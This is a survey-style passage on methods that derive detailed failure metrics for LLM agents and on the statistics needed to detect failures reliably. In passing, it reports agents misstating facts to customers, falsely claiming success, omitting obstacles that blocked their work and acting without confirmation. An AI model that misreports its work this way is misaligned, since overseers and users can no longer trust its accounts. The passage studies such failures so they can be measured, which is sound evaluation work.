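The main test compared how the combined score and human ratings ranked new outputs. Kendall's tau measures their agreement, and is 1 if every pair is in the same order, 0 if agreement is no better than chance and −1 if every pair is reversed. The table compares *AutoMetrics* with an LLM judge given the human raters' original instructions.

| Task | Judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini |
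|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Code suggestions | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Travel plans | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

*AutoMetrics* beat the judge in nine of the ten comparisons, but if there are no ties, a tau of 0.38 means that it orders only about 69% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Travel planning, taken from CoGym, is the only task that involves an agent, and its result depended heavily on the model. The estimates for this task are also very uncertain because only 72 plans were rated. The ratings concern the finished plan, so they may reveal little about how the agent worked with the user.

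A case study on τ-bench deals with agent behaviour more directly. An agent attempted 25 airline tasks eight times each, and the benchmark's verdicts replaced human ratings. The method selected five metrics, then dropped two because their weights were negative. The remaining three measured whether the agent complied with the airline's rules, transferred customers to a human when appropriate, and applied membership benefits correctly. These are more detailed than "fulfilled the request", though complying with the rules still covers many behaviours.

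*AutoMetrics* warns that metrics based on so few tasks can reflect quirks of the data, and recommends that experts review them. The automatic filter can also remove a metric for something that the agent ought to do. For example, if an agent checks a customer's identity mainly on difficult requests, checking will correlate with failure and get a negative weight, so the filter would remove that metric.

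### What each method needs and misses

The methods differ most in the failures that they are likely to miss. The table includes *AutoLibra*, from the previous section, for comparison.

| Method | Needs | Yields | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaMAST | Logs from one agent system | Usually about 20 failure codes | Faults that its models overlook |
| AutoTraceGT | Logs and, for tagging categories, outcomes | Categories of good and bad behaviour | Faults that its models overlook |
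| Taxi | Logs | Clusters of similar steps | Faults in steps that look normal by themselves |
| RubricForge | Runs with success labels | A rubric that gives one verdict | Faults in runs that pass the benchmark |
| *AutoMetrics* | About 80 ratings | About five weighted metrics | Faults that raters don't notice |
| *AutoLibra* | A written comment on each run | Roughly six to ten metrics | Faults that commenters don't mention |

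In the τ-bench run, the agent made the right booking but told the customer that an 11 pm flight left at 5 pm. The run is labelled a success, so RubricForge would count a judge as wrong if it noticed the error and failed the run. A customer who rates the conversation straight away will probably give it a thumbs up, which AutoMetrics would count in the agent's favour. AdaMAST could produce a code for misreported facts, but only if its models compare the message with the tool result.

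Success labels are better at showing whether a behaviour predicts failure. Lu and colleagues tested this by using their induced categories to predict failure from the first half of a run. For all four models tested, these categories predicted failure better than categories from a simpler prompt on bug-fixing tasks, but worse on customer-service tasks. Categories that describe behaviour well are therefore not always the best predictors.

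A developer who has both logs and outcome labels can draw candidate codes from the logs, then compare successful and failed attempts at the same task to see which codes predict failure. Codes for faults that are harmful in themselves should stay on the list even if they don't predict failure.

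## Do detailed metrics find failures that broad categories miss?

A detailed metric can improve on a broad category in three different ways:

- **Splitting:** it divides a known category into parts, as "ending errors" divides into stopping early and claiming success falsely.
- **Discovery:** it names a failure that isn't on the existing list at all.
- **Concealed change:** it shows that one fault became rarer while another became more common, so that the total hardly moved.

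The evidence required depends on what a detailed metric is said to reveal. To show that a broad category contains several kinds of failure, evaluators only need to look more closely at failures that people have already labelled. To show that a failure is new, they must check that it fits no existing category. To show that broad categories hid a change between two sets of runs, they must apply the same detailed labels to both sets.

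Zhu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between experts' existing hand-written categories for three datasets and the metrics that *AutoLibra* induced from comments. They concluded that the induced metrics are more concrete and that the experts had overlooked some of them. The first conclusion is better supported than the second.

### WebVoyager: getting stuck in four ways

*WebVoyager* (2024) introduced a set of web tasks and an agent that works mainly from screenshots. It sampled 300 tasks and gave each failed run one main reason for failure. The table compares these reasons with the induced metrics. The percentages for the metrics show how often the judge rated a run −1.

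| Expert category | Share of failed runs | Induced metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation stuck | 44% | Error recovery (15%); step efficiency (13%); navigation accuracy (11%); handling access barriers (2%) |
| Visual grounding | 25% | None |
| Hallucination | 22% | Accuracy of information and verification (16%) |
| Prompt misalignment | 9% | Relevance of results (9%) |
| None | | Final output and summary (18%); query and search strategy (7%) |

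"Navigation stuck" mostly means that the agent used up its 15 steps, so it describes how a run ended rather than what went wrong. An agent that keeps repeating a useless click needs a different fix from one that opens the wrong page. The four induced metrics are useful because they help separate such cases.

The two metrics that Zhu and colleagues call new are less convincing. *WebVoyager* describes several ways of getting stuck, and the first is a search query so imprecise that irrelevant results overwhelm the agent. The search metric therefore measures a problem that the experts had already described. Handling access barriers, which Zhu and colleagues classify under "navigation stuck", is more plausibly new, because the experts' description of that category doesn't mention barriers. But the 2% figure for it is based on only a couple of runs.

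The metric for the final output is more likely to find failures that the broad categories miss. The experts labelled only failed runs, so they had no category for a correct answer with a poor summary. Their "hallucination" category overlaps with the metric somewhat, because it includes answers that meet only part of the request. Whether the method produces this metric may also depend on which runs it starts from. Zhu and colleagues list 12 metrics from another induction on WebVoyager, including one for search terms but none specifically for the final summary.

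### Why the induced metrics missed visual errors

None of the induced metrics matches visual grounding, the experts' second-largest category. This category covers errors in reading the screen, such as confusing two adjacent buttons or mistaking a number on a calendar for a label that the software adds to clickable elements. Zhu and colleagues explain that *AutoLibra* uses only an agent's behaviour and can't interpret its neural representations.

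This explanation is doubtful, because the *WebVoyager* team couldn't see inside the model either. They had screenshots, whereas *AutoLibra*'s commenters read every run as text. A text log can show that the agent clicked the wrong button, but not that the right one was next to it. The same error may therefore have counted against navigation accuracy, which records the wrong click but not its cause.

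It is also possible that the runs contained few visual errors. Zhu and colleagues chose text to keep the format the same for agents and people, which suggests that their agents also read text and so had no screenshots to misread. Methods that use only logs can sometimes detect perceptual errors. For example, one of the codes that AdaMAST induced from TRAIL's traces is for misreading multimedia content.

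### Do the WebVoyager frequencies match?

The four metrics under "navigation stuck" add up to 41%, which isn't directly comparable to the experts' 44%. The experts' figure is a share of failed runs, with one reason per run. The judge can give a run −1 on several metrics, even if the run succeeded.

A rough conversion is possible. The *WebVoyager* agent completed 59% of all its tasks. If it did equally well on the sampled tasks, the share of all runs that got stuck was:

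0.44 × (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.18

If the induced percentages are also shares of all runs, between 15% and 41% of runs had at least one of the four faults. The share is 15% if the faults overlapped as much as possible, and 41% if no run had more than one. The expert figure of 18% falls within this range, but the range is too wide to give that figure much support.

The identical 9% figures for prompt misalignment and relevance of results are even less informative, because prompt misalignment has little to do with whether search results are relevant. It covers output that the software can't turn into an action, and agents that answer while acknowledging that the task is unfinished.

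The expert figures also describe an agent from 2024. *WebNavigator* (2026) examined the failed WebArena runs of a newer agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 9% of failures came from running out of steps. The largest category, at 59%, was "execution failure", in which the agent reached the right page but gave a wrong answer, used the wrong format, missed a constraint or misjudged whether it had finished. The benchmarks differ, so this doesn't establish a trend, but the largest category again combines faults that need different fixes.

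### Sotopia: recovering a definition

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) bases its categories on theory from sociology, psychology and economics rather than on failed runs. It evaluates agents that play characters in social situations on seven dimensions: goal completion, believability, knowledge, secrets, relationships, social rules, and financial and material benefits.

*AutoLibra* recovered goal completion and produced three metrics that fall under believability: conversational naturalness, consistency with the character's personality, and use of the character's identity in context. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that believability is too broad. However, Zhou and colleagues already define believability by two criteria, naturalness and consistency with the character. The new metrics largely match that definition but rate each part separately, whereas the original framework gives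 one score for both.

Zhu and colleagues also report four metrics that the original dimensions did not cover, although their table lists only three: negotiation tactics (14%), adaptability in dialogue (7%), and responsiveness and ending the conversation properly (5%). If an agent gets a low score for goal completion because it failed to sell a car at its target price, a metric for negotiation tactics could show the developer that it gave in to the first low offer. But goal completion already records the poor result, so the tactics metric explains a known failure more than it finds a new one.

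The 19% failure rate that Zhu and colleagues report for goal achievement can't be compared with the 14% they give for Sotopia's goal completion, because Sotopia scores goal completion from 0 to 10 and doesn't report a failure rate. They say that the figures for goals and believability roughly match. If 14% is the average shortfall from full marks, it could mean that every agent scored 8.6, or that 14% of agents scored 0 and the rest scored 10, and only the second case resembles a 14% failure rate.

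The failure rates for the three induced believability metrics are also very small, at 5%, 2% and 1%, and human reviewers accepted only 85% of the judge's ratings on Sotopia. With 100 annotated runs, a rate of 1% is a single run, which could be the result of one mistaken rating.

### The dimensions that commenters left out

Five of Sotopia's seven dimensions have no counterpart among the induced metrics. Zhu and colleagues argue that separate metrics for three of them (knowledge, secrets and financial benefits) would be redundant, because goal completion and believability often capture the same behaviour. They describe the behaviours behind the other two, relationships and social rules, as long-tailed, meaning each is too rare to form a metric.

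The way people write comments probably contributes to this. Zhou and colleagues score social rules from −10 to 0 because they regard following the rules as a baseline that earns no credit. A commenter is similarly unlikely to write "the agent broke no laws". Relationships are also easy to overlook, because someone watching two friends bargain over a car will probably notice the price but may not consider whether the friends are still on good terms unless a form includes a question about it.

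Scoring secret-keeping as part of goal completion can hide failures. If an agent sells a car at a good price but reveals something its character wanted to keep private, it gets full marks for the goal and the score doesn't show the leak. Zhou and colleagues found that models were at risk of both revealing secrets and violating social rules, so these dimensions cover real failures. A list of dimensions drawn from theory makes evaluators check for rare harms that an open-ended comment may never mention.

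### CoGym: the closest comparison

The CoGym figures are the most comparable of the three sets. In Shao and colleagues' study, three authors labelled 150 runs that involved real users, and the percentages are the shares of runs with at least one error in each category. *AutoLibra* used comments from users in the same study. The last column below shows the possible share of runs with at least one −1 rating in each group, again assuming that the induced percentages are shares of all runs.

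| Expert category | Experts | Induced metrics matched to it | Possible combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 65% | Responsiveness and efficiency (75%); communication clarity and notification (8%) | 75–83% |
| Situational awareness | 40% | Following instructions (24%) | 24% |
| Planning | 39% | Refinement and adaptability (47%); autonomy and proactiveness (28%) | 47–75% |
| Environment awareness | 28% | Content quality (16%); search accuracy (13%); data analysis (2%) | 16–31% |
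| Personalization | 16% | Interface and user experience (23%) | 23% |

Zhu and colleagues say that these failure rates roughly match as well. Both methods rank communication first, but only the range for environment awareness includes the experts' figure. The other ranges are 7 to 16 percentage points away from the experts' figures, even at their nearest ends. Some of the difference may be because the two teams didn't use exactly the same set of runs.

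The comparison also leaves out most of the experts' detail. Shao and colleagues divided their five categories into 26 error types and reported a frequency for each, so the hand-written list for CoGym is nearly three times as long as the induced one. Under communication, for example, agents gave no progress update in 33% of runs, didn't confirm an action before taking it in 29%, and didn't estimate how long the work would take in 15%. The induced metric for communication clarity and notification has a failure rate of only 8%.

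CoGym contains some plausible discoveries, but the matching obscures them. None of the 26 error types covers an agent that is slow or freezes. The closest, the missing time estimate, is a different complaint. Users' remarks about speed went into "responsiveness and efficiency", the most common induced failure. Similarly, none of the experts' three personalization errors (rigid templates, vague questions and ignored preferences) concerns the interface. Shao and colleagues deliberately limited their analysis to the agent, so they had reason to leave the interface out. But someone who wants to know why users are unhappy would need both metrics.

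### Mostly splits, with some discoveries

AdaMAST's results on TRAIL follow the same pattern. Cemri and colleagues report that 28 of the 29 induced codes have a clear counterpart among TRAIL's 20 hand-made categories. For example, TRAIL's single label for misread tool output corresponds to six induced codes, including one for extracting the wrong piece of text and one for combining sources whose data are organised differently. These distinctions could be useful, but at most one of the 29 codes describes a failure that TRAIL's categories don't cover. That count may be too low, because matching was based on the closest category for each code, which favours finding a match.

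Two findings described earlier are better evidence that detailed metrics find failures broad categories miss: AutoTraceGT's categories with no match in the human lists, and the GitHub failures that MAST had no category for.

Finding missed failures seems to depend more on who examines the runs and what they look at than on how detailed the metrics are. MAST came from conversations between agents and has no label for an outside service that stops working. Even a broad category such as "External service failure" would fill that gap. CoGym's list of 26 types omitted slowness because the analysts were studying the agent's conduct, not because the types were too coarse. Dividing a list more finely reliably splits existing categories, but an evaluator also needs new kinds of runs or observers to find missing failures.

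### When the total stays the same

AdaMAST provides the main example of a concealed change. Cemri and colleagues used its failure codes to guide a search that repeatedly rewrote a team of agents for OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. This section covers what the codes showed about the team's failures, and a later section covers whether such feedback improves agents.

By iteration 92, the judge no longer found 12 of the 28 types of failure on the list. The number of failures it found per iteration stayed roughly constant, so a developer who tracked only that total would have concluded that little had changed. But when Cemri and colleagues weighted the failures by severity, the total fell by 23%, from 16.9 to 13.0. Errors in mathematical knowledge and reasoning fell from 32% of failures found in the first 30 iterations to 26% in the last 37. Errors tied to one agent's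 role rose from 40% to 47% as the search added more roles.

Some of the 12 codes may have disappeared because AdaMAST revised its list. It did so three times during the run, and the final list had only 16 codes. If it merges two codes, one of them stops firing even if the agents behave as before. The firing rates also cover only 36 of the 97 iterations, so a rare failure could be missing from them by chance.

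In a second analysis, Cemri and colleagues avoided the problem of a changing list by applying the final list to several finished systems, all tested on the same 655 problems. A judge gave each failure one main label. The table shows the system the search started from and two it produced, one guided by MAST's fixed list and the other by AdaMAST's codes.

| Main failure | Starting system | MAST-guided | AdaMAST-guided |
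|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reasoning by a solver | 67 | 32 | 34 |
| Wrong output format | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Instruction not followed | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Misinterpreted definition | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong final answer from a checker | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| All other types | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| Total | 107 | 61 | 55 |

The AdaMAST-guided system has about half as many failures as the starting system, but it has eight checker errors where the starting system had none. The other improved system has a similar total but needs different repairs. It still has 12 failures involving formats and instructions, while the AdaMAST-guided system has none of these and needs its checker fixed.

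The difference in checker errors is unlikely to be chance. If both improved systems were equally prone to these errors, all eight would fall in one system about once in 128 times (2 × 0.5⁸), although comparing many rows makes it more likely that some gap this large appears by chance. By the same reasoning, the difference between four and six misinterpreted definitions could easily be chance.

The labels are less certain than the totals. The list of labels came from the AdaMAST-guided search, so it may describe that system's failures better than the others'. The table also has only 61 labels for the MAST-guided system, although that system got about 69 problems wrong.

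### Real and simulated users

CoGym provides a similar example with human labels. Shao and colleagues applied their 26 error types to 150 runs with real users and 150 with users simulated by a language model. Errors in situational awareness occurred at similar rates, in 40% of runs with real users and 47% with simulated ones. Within that category, however, agents took critical actions without confirmation in 18% of runs with real users but only 8% with simulated ones, while they asked repetitive questions in 13% and 26%, respectively. A developer who tested only with simulated users could estimate the rate of the broad category fairly accurately and still underestimate unconfirmed actions by more than half.

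Some of this difference may come from the agents, since the real users all worked with GPT-4o, while the simulated experiments also included other models. A changing definition is a less likely explanation here than in the AdaMAST run, because the same people applied the same list to both sets.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An average over all the tests could have hidden both changes.

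The claim about concealed change therefore has the clearest practical support of the three. Splitting broad categories is common and often useful, though some splits that researchers present as new were already in the experts' descriptions. Detailed metrics do find failures that broad categories miss, but *AutoLibra*'s comparison gives only a few plausible cases, and its metrics missed failures that the experts had listed.

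### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with one set of runs, including successful ones, and give everyone the same evidence, which for a web agent includes screenshots as well as text. One group would write broad categories, and another would write detailed metrics or derive them from data, using the same amount of human time. A third group, which had seen neither list, would record every failure it could find, to serve as the reference.

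The same annotators would then apply every level of both lists to held-out runs. The nine induced metrics would be compared with the 26 expert types as well as the five headings above them. Results for both lists would also use the same measure, instead of a mix of shares of failed runs, shares of all runs and scores out of ten.

The results should show which failures each list misses that the other captures. Suppose the reference contains 40 failures, of which the broad list captures 30 and the detailed list 32, with 26 captured by both. The detailed list alone then captures six failures, and the broad list alone captures four. If those four include every unauthorised payment, the broad list may be the better choice despite capturing fewer failures overall.

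To test whether the broad categories hide changes in behaviour, the evaluators would fix both lists in advance and apply them to two versions of the agent on the same tasks, without knowing which version produced each run. They should also name beforehand the changes that would affect a decision, such as a rise in false claims of success. Otherwise, anyone who checks enough labels will probably find one whose frequency changed by chance.

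## How many trajectories do detailed metrics need?

Detailed metrics usually need more data than a success rate, because each label applies to only some trajectories. Fifty trajectories can be enough to draft a list of an agent's common failures. Finding rare failures, or showing that one has become more frequent, can take thousands.

### One taxonomy at several levels of detail

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured broad and detailed labels on the same runs. Most of these runs are debates in which three, five or seven LLM agents answer a question independently, read each other's answers and revise their own, for up to five rounds. If they still disagree, a moderator picks the final answer. The questions cover subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer,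 and the researchers based their taxonomy on the 3,211 of these that went beyond the first round.

The team built the taxonomy in five steps:

1. They fixed six parent categories in advance: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence.
2. A language model summarised each failed debate and gave it three to eight short tags, each with evidence.
3. After merging near-duplicate tags, they had the model sort the tags into the parent categories and propose labels within each one. They removed overlapping labels by hand.
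4. They clustered the tags that fitted nowhere, and a model checked each cluster for a missing label.
5. They split some of the largest labels into subtypes in the same way.

The result has 26 detailed labels under the six parents. Three of the labels are divided into 11 subtypes. One of these three, "premature consensus", means that the agents settle on an answer without checking it. Its subtypes include agents that agree because the others do and groups that never move on from an early answer.

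To test the taxonomy, three annotators read each of 200 failed debates and described what went wrong without seeing the labels. They then labelled the same debates using the taxonomy.

| Measure | Parent categories | Detailed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Errors described by people that fit the taxonomy | 98.1% | 93.4% |
| Agreement between annotators (Jaccard) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Match between automatic and human labels (F1) | 0.91 | 0.84 |

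The Jaccard score is the number of labels that both annotators chose, divided by the number that either chose. F1 compares the automatic labels with the final human ones:

F1 = 2 × matching labels / (automatic labels + human labels)

The detailed labels do slightly worse on all three measures, partly because raters have to draw finer distinctions (see the next section). But neither Jaccard nor F1 subtracts chance agreement, which is much higher for the parent categories. Recovery failures occur in 95% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83%. If human labels are about as common as the automatic ones, ticking every parent category except communication for every debate would give an F1 of about 0.77, while the best fixed set of detailed labels would give only about 0.47. The automatic labels therefore improve on blind guessing by much more at the detailed level.

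Two hundred debates are also too few to test the rarest labels. One label, for misreading a tool's output, applies to 14 of the 3,211 debates, so a random sample of 200 would contain about one example.

### How many runs it takes to find a failure

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 50 runs. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires 3/p runs, where p is the fraction of runs in which the behaviour occurs.

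To test how quickly their taxonomy saturates, Pitre and colleagues drew random samples of the failed debates and counted the labels that appeared. Samples of 50 contained all six parents and all 11 subtypes, but only 80.8% of the 26 detailed labels. Although the subtypes are the most specific level, they were easier to find than the detailed labels because the team subdivided only the three most common labels. Even the rarest subtype occurs in 4.8% of the debates, whereas nine of the 26 labels occur in fewer than 5% and one, sycophancy, occurs in a single debate. The amount of data needed to find a label depends on how rare it is, and specific labels require more only because they are usually rarer.

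The published counts for each label are enough to predict the results closely. The last column is the sum of the 26 labels' chances of appearing in a sample of that size.

| Debates sampled | Detailed labels found | Predicted from the label counts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% | 83% |
| 200 | 91.9% | 91% |
| 500 | 95.4% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 99% |

These figures understate the work of making a new taxonomy, because the labels already existed and one example was enough to count a label as found. An analyst starting from nothing may need several examples to notice a pattern and define it. A behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs has a 92% chance of appearing in at least one of 50 runs, but only a 46% chance of appearing in three or more.

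The percentages also leave out any failure that the full set of 3,211 debates didn't contain. Analysts can't know how many types they are missing, but they can estimate an upper limit on how common those types are. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), annotators drafted a codebook from 50 runs of a coding agent and declared saturation when a set of 150 cases required no new categories. Even if none of the 150 cases had helped shape the codebook, the result would be consistent with unlisted types occurring in up to 2% of cases.

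Another approach is to count the types that have been seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses to analyse how models handle rare facts, works as follows:

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ observations whose type occurs only once / all observations

If analysts have coded 60 failures and six are each the only example of their type, the next failure has about a 10% chance of needing a new code. The estimate works only if analysts keep their one-off codes. Pitre and colleagues told their model not to preserve tiny one-off labels, so the estimate doesn't work for their list.

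The stopping rule also matters when a model does the coding. AutoTraceGT stops when additions make up less than 20% of the changes to its codebook, which took a median of four batches. When Lu and colleagues lowered the limit to 10%, one model needed seven more batches on average. Of the methods they compared for choosing which runs to read, random sampling reached the stopping point soonest. Choosing runs based on the current codebook took longer but left fewer categories with only a few examples.

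### Comparing two versions of an agent

Finding a failure takes fewer runs than showing that it has become more common. Suppose an agent makes false claims of success in 3 of 100 runs, and a new version does so in 8 of 100. The rate seems to have more than doubled, but if both versions were equally prone to false claims, the 11 cases would still split at least this unevenly more than a fifth of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a slight drop in the rate to a rise of about 11 percentage points.

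To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly this many runs:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Rate in old version | Rate in new version | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 90 |
| 10% | 20% | 196 |
| 3% | 8% | 322 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this calculation before the runs and using a paired test if both versions attempt the same tasks. A paired test such as McNemar's counts only the tasks on which the versions differ. If the new version made false claims on the same three tasks as the old one and on five others, all five differences would point the same way. That would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so the result would be borderline. If the new version's eight tasks with false claims included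 none of the old version's three, pairing would hardly help.

Repeating tasks also helps, because an agent's results can vary between runs of the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents through all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times. Depending on the agent and setting, the highest and lowest success rates from the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words. They calculate that, with a typical amount of variation, a reliable test of a 2-point improvement requires nine passes per agent, or 4,500 runs, and a 1-point improvement requires 36 passes.

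However, five attempts at one task tell an evaluator less about other tasks than single attempts at five tasks would. If attempts at the same task have correlated results, the effective number of runs is:

effective runs = runs / [1 + (attempts per task − 1) × correlation]

With 20 tasks, five attempts at each and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, 100 runs give about as much information as 33 independent ones. An evaluator who wants to know how common a behaviour is in general should therefore usually add tasks before adding attempts.

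### Testing many labels at once

A success rate gives an evaluator one number to test, while MAST gives 14. If nothing has changed between two versions and the labels are independent, the chance that at least one of the 14 tests gives a false alarm at the 5% level is:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

With 20 labels, as in TRAIL, the chance is 64%, and with the 65 types in Li and colleagues' taxonomy it is 96%.

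In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 12 bug-fixing tasks that no agent solved with 25 that every agent solved, using 90 features of the tasks. Five features differed significantly at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce 4.5 on average, so the weaker differences could easily be noise. The strongest difference was in the number of tests that the fix has to make pass. It is harder to dismiss, because a difference at least that large would occur less than 0.1% of the time if there were no real one (p < 0.001).

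The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 14 labels, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real changes harder to detect. The comparison of 3% with 8% would need about 580 runs per version instead of 322. Arawjo (2026) points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that the correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are related. For comparing many models or prompts on the same set of at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the correlations between tests.

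The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a limit that rises with k:

limit = 0.05 × k / number of tests

The evaluator finds the largest p-value within its limit, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Suppose the four smallest of 14 p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.010 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.0036, 0.0071, 0.0107 and 0.0143, so the first three results pass. Under Bonferroni's correction, only the first would pass. The more lenient rule suits a search for problems to investigate, where a false alarm wastes an afternoon of reading. A company that would withdraw a product because of one bad label should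 use Bonferroni's correction.

### Runs that a metric can't use

A metric may use far fewer runs than were collected. *AutoLibra* scores a metric only on runs where it applies, and Zhu and colleagues used 18 commented runs in each round of improving an agent. If a metric applies to 40% of 18 runs, it is scored on about seven. If the judge rates five of those seven positively, the score is 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 92%. Arawjo's evalstats software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

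The runs where a metric applies can also change between versions of an agent. In a hypothetical example, an old version searches the web in 20 easy runs and chooses good search terms in 18 of them, scoring 90%. A new version also searches in 20 harder runs where the old one would have guessed, and chooses well in 32 of the 40. Its score falls to 80%, even though it may be no worse on the easy tasks and has stopped guessing on the hard ones. Reporting the number of runs behind each score would make it easier to notice that the set of runs has changed.

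Some runs can't be labelled. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of early warnings of agent failure, AI reviewers examined 500 failed runs for five kinds of faulty process. They found at least one in 224 runs and only other problems in 129, and could not assess the remaining 147. They thus found these faults in 45% of all the sampled runs but 63% of those they could assess. The better estimate depends on whether the unassessable runs resemble the others.

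### More judge labels don't remove bias

An LLM judge can label thousands of runs cheaply, but when a behaviour is rare, even a small error rate can make most of the judge's flags wrong. Suppose a fault occurs in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the judge finds all ten but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20 runs. About two thirds of its flags are then wrong, and labelling 10,000 runs would not change that proportion.

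Bias also distorts comparisons. A judge that favours long answers may score a new version higher just because it writes more, and a larger sample makes this false improvement look more certain. In simulations, Arawjo found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people.

Prediction-powered inference corrects for errors in the judge's scores. People label a random subset of the runs, and the method uses the judge's errors on that subset to adjust the results for the whole set. Arawjo estimates that if the judge's scores explain 40% of the variation in human scores, adding them has about the same effect as having 1.5 times as many human labels. Fifty human-labelled runs plus a large number of judge-labelled ones would then be about as informative as 75 human-labelled runs. The number of human labels therefore still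 limits how small a change the evaluator can detect.

### Errors in successful runs

Even a precise count of errors in failed runs doesn't show whether those errors matter. Pitre and colleagues also had a language model label errors in 500 successful debates without telling it how they ended, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table shows the share of debates with each kind of error, excluding programming tasks.

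| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus (a consensus label) | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing (a recovery label) | 8% | 60% |

If half of all debates fail and every failed debate contains an error, knowing that a debate contains an error raises the chance that it failed from 50% to only 52%. Knowing that it has a more detailed label, persistent wrong framing, raises the chance to 88%. This label means that the agents keep misreading the problem after a correction. Reasoning errors, which a developer might try to fix first, don't help predict failure.

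The comparison between failed and successful debates has two weaknesses. First, the model that labelled the failed debates was told that they had failed, while the successful ones were labelled without any information about the outcome. Pitre and colleagues suspect that this is why communication errors appear more common in successful debates (35%) than in failed ones (18%), and they interpret only large gaps. Second, some labels are partly defined by the outcome. For example, "Failed recovery after disagreement" covers agents that don't turn a disagreement into a correct final answer, so a debate that ends correctly should almost never receive it. Part of the gap in recovery errors therefore comes from how the label is defined.

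Coding agents show a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs on command-line tasks had recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of an error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs, while in failed runs they did so before the run became unrecoverable only 37% of the time. Measuring whether agents respond to error messages would therefore be more useful than measuring whether they receive them.

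### Longer runs and harder tasks

Task difficulty can reverse the link between a behaviour and failure. In the following hypothetical data, failed runs are shorter than successful ones on both easy and hard tasks, but twice as long when all tasks are combined.

| Tasks | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 runs, averaging 21 steps | 10 runs, averaging 18 steps |
| Hard | 10 runs, averaging 62 steps | 90 runs, averaging 55 steps |
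| All | 100 runs, averaging 25 steps | 100 runs, averaging 51 steps |

The reversal happens because hard tasks take more steps and fail more often. More runs of the same kind would only produce the same misleading total.

Something like this happened with real coding agents. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were longer on average for every agent and benchmark it examined, and suggested that stopping runs early could save computing power. But *Beyond Resolution Rates* found the opposite when it compared different agents on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks. Stopping every long run would therefore also stop many agents that were about to succeed.

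This doesn't show that taking more steps helps, because the agents that solve a given task tend to be the stronger ones and may simply work more thoroughly. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task, so they couldn't rule this out by comparing repeated attempts. Controlling for difficulty by estimating it from a task's features is also hard. For example, the 12 unsolved tasks mentioned above each required changing at most ten lines in a single file, and human annotators had rated them as easy.

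Debates between agents have the same problem. When agents agreed in the first round, their answer was right 82% of the time, compared with 46% when the debate went on longer. The questions they agree on at once are probably easier, so stopping every debate after one round wouldn't raise accuracy to 82%.

### Larger teams with different failures

When Pitre and colleagues compared two ways of organising the agents, they used the same questions for both to control for difficulty. They ran 252 tests, which would produce about 13 false positives at the 5% level if nothing had any effect, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

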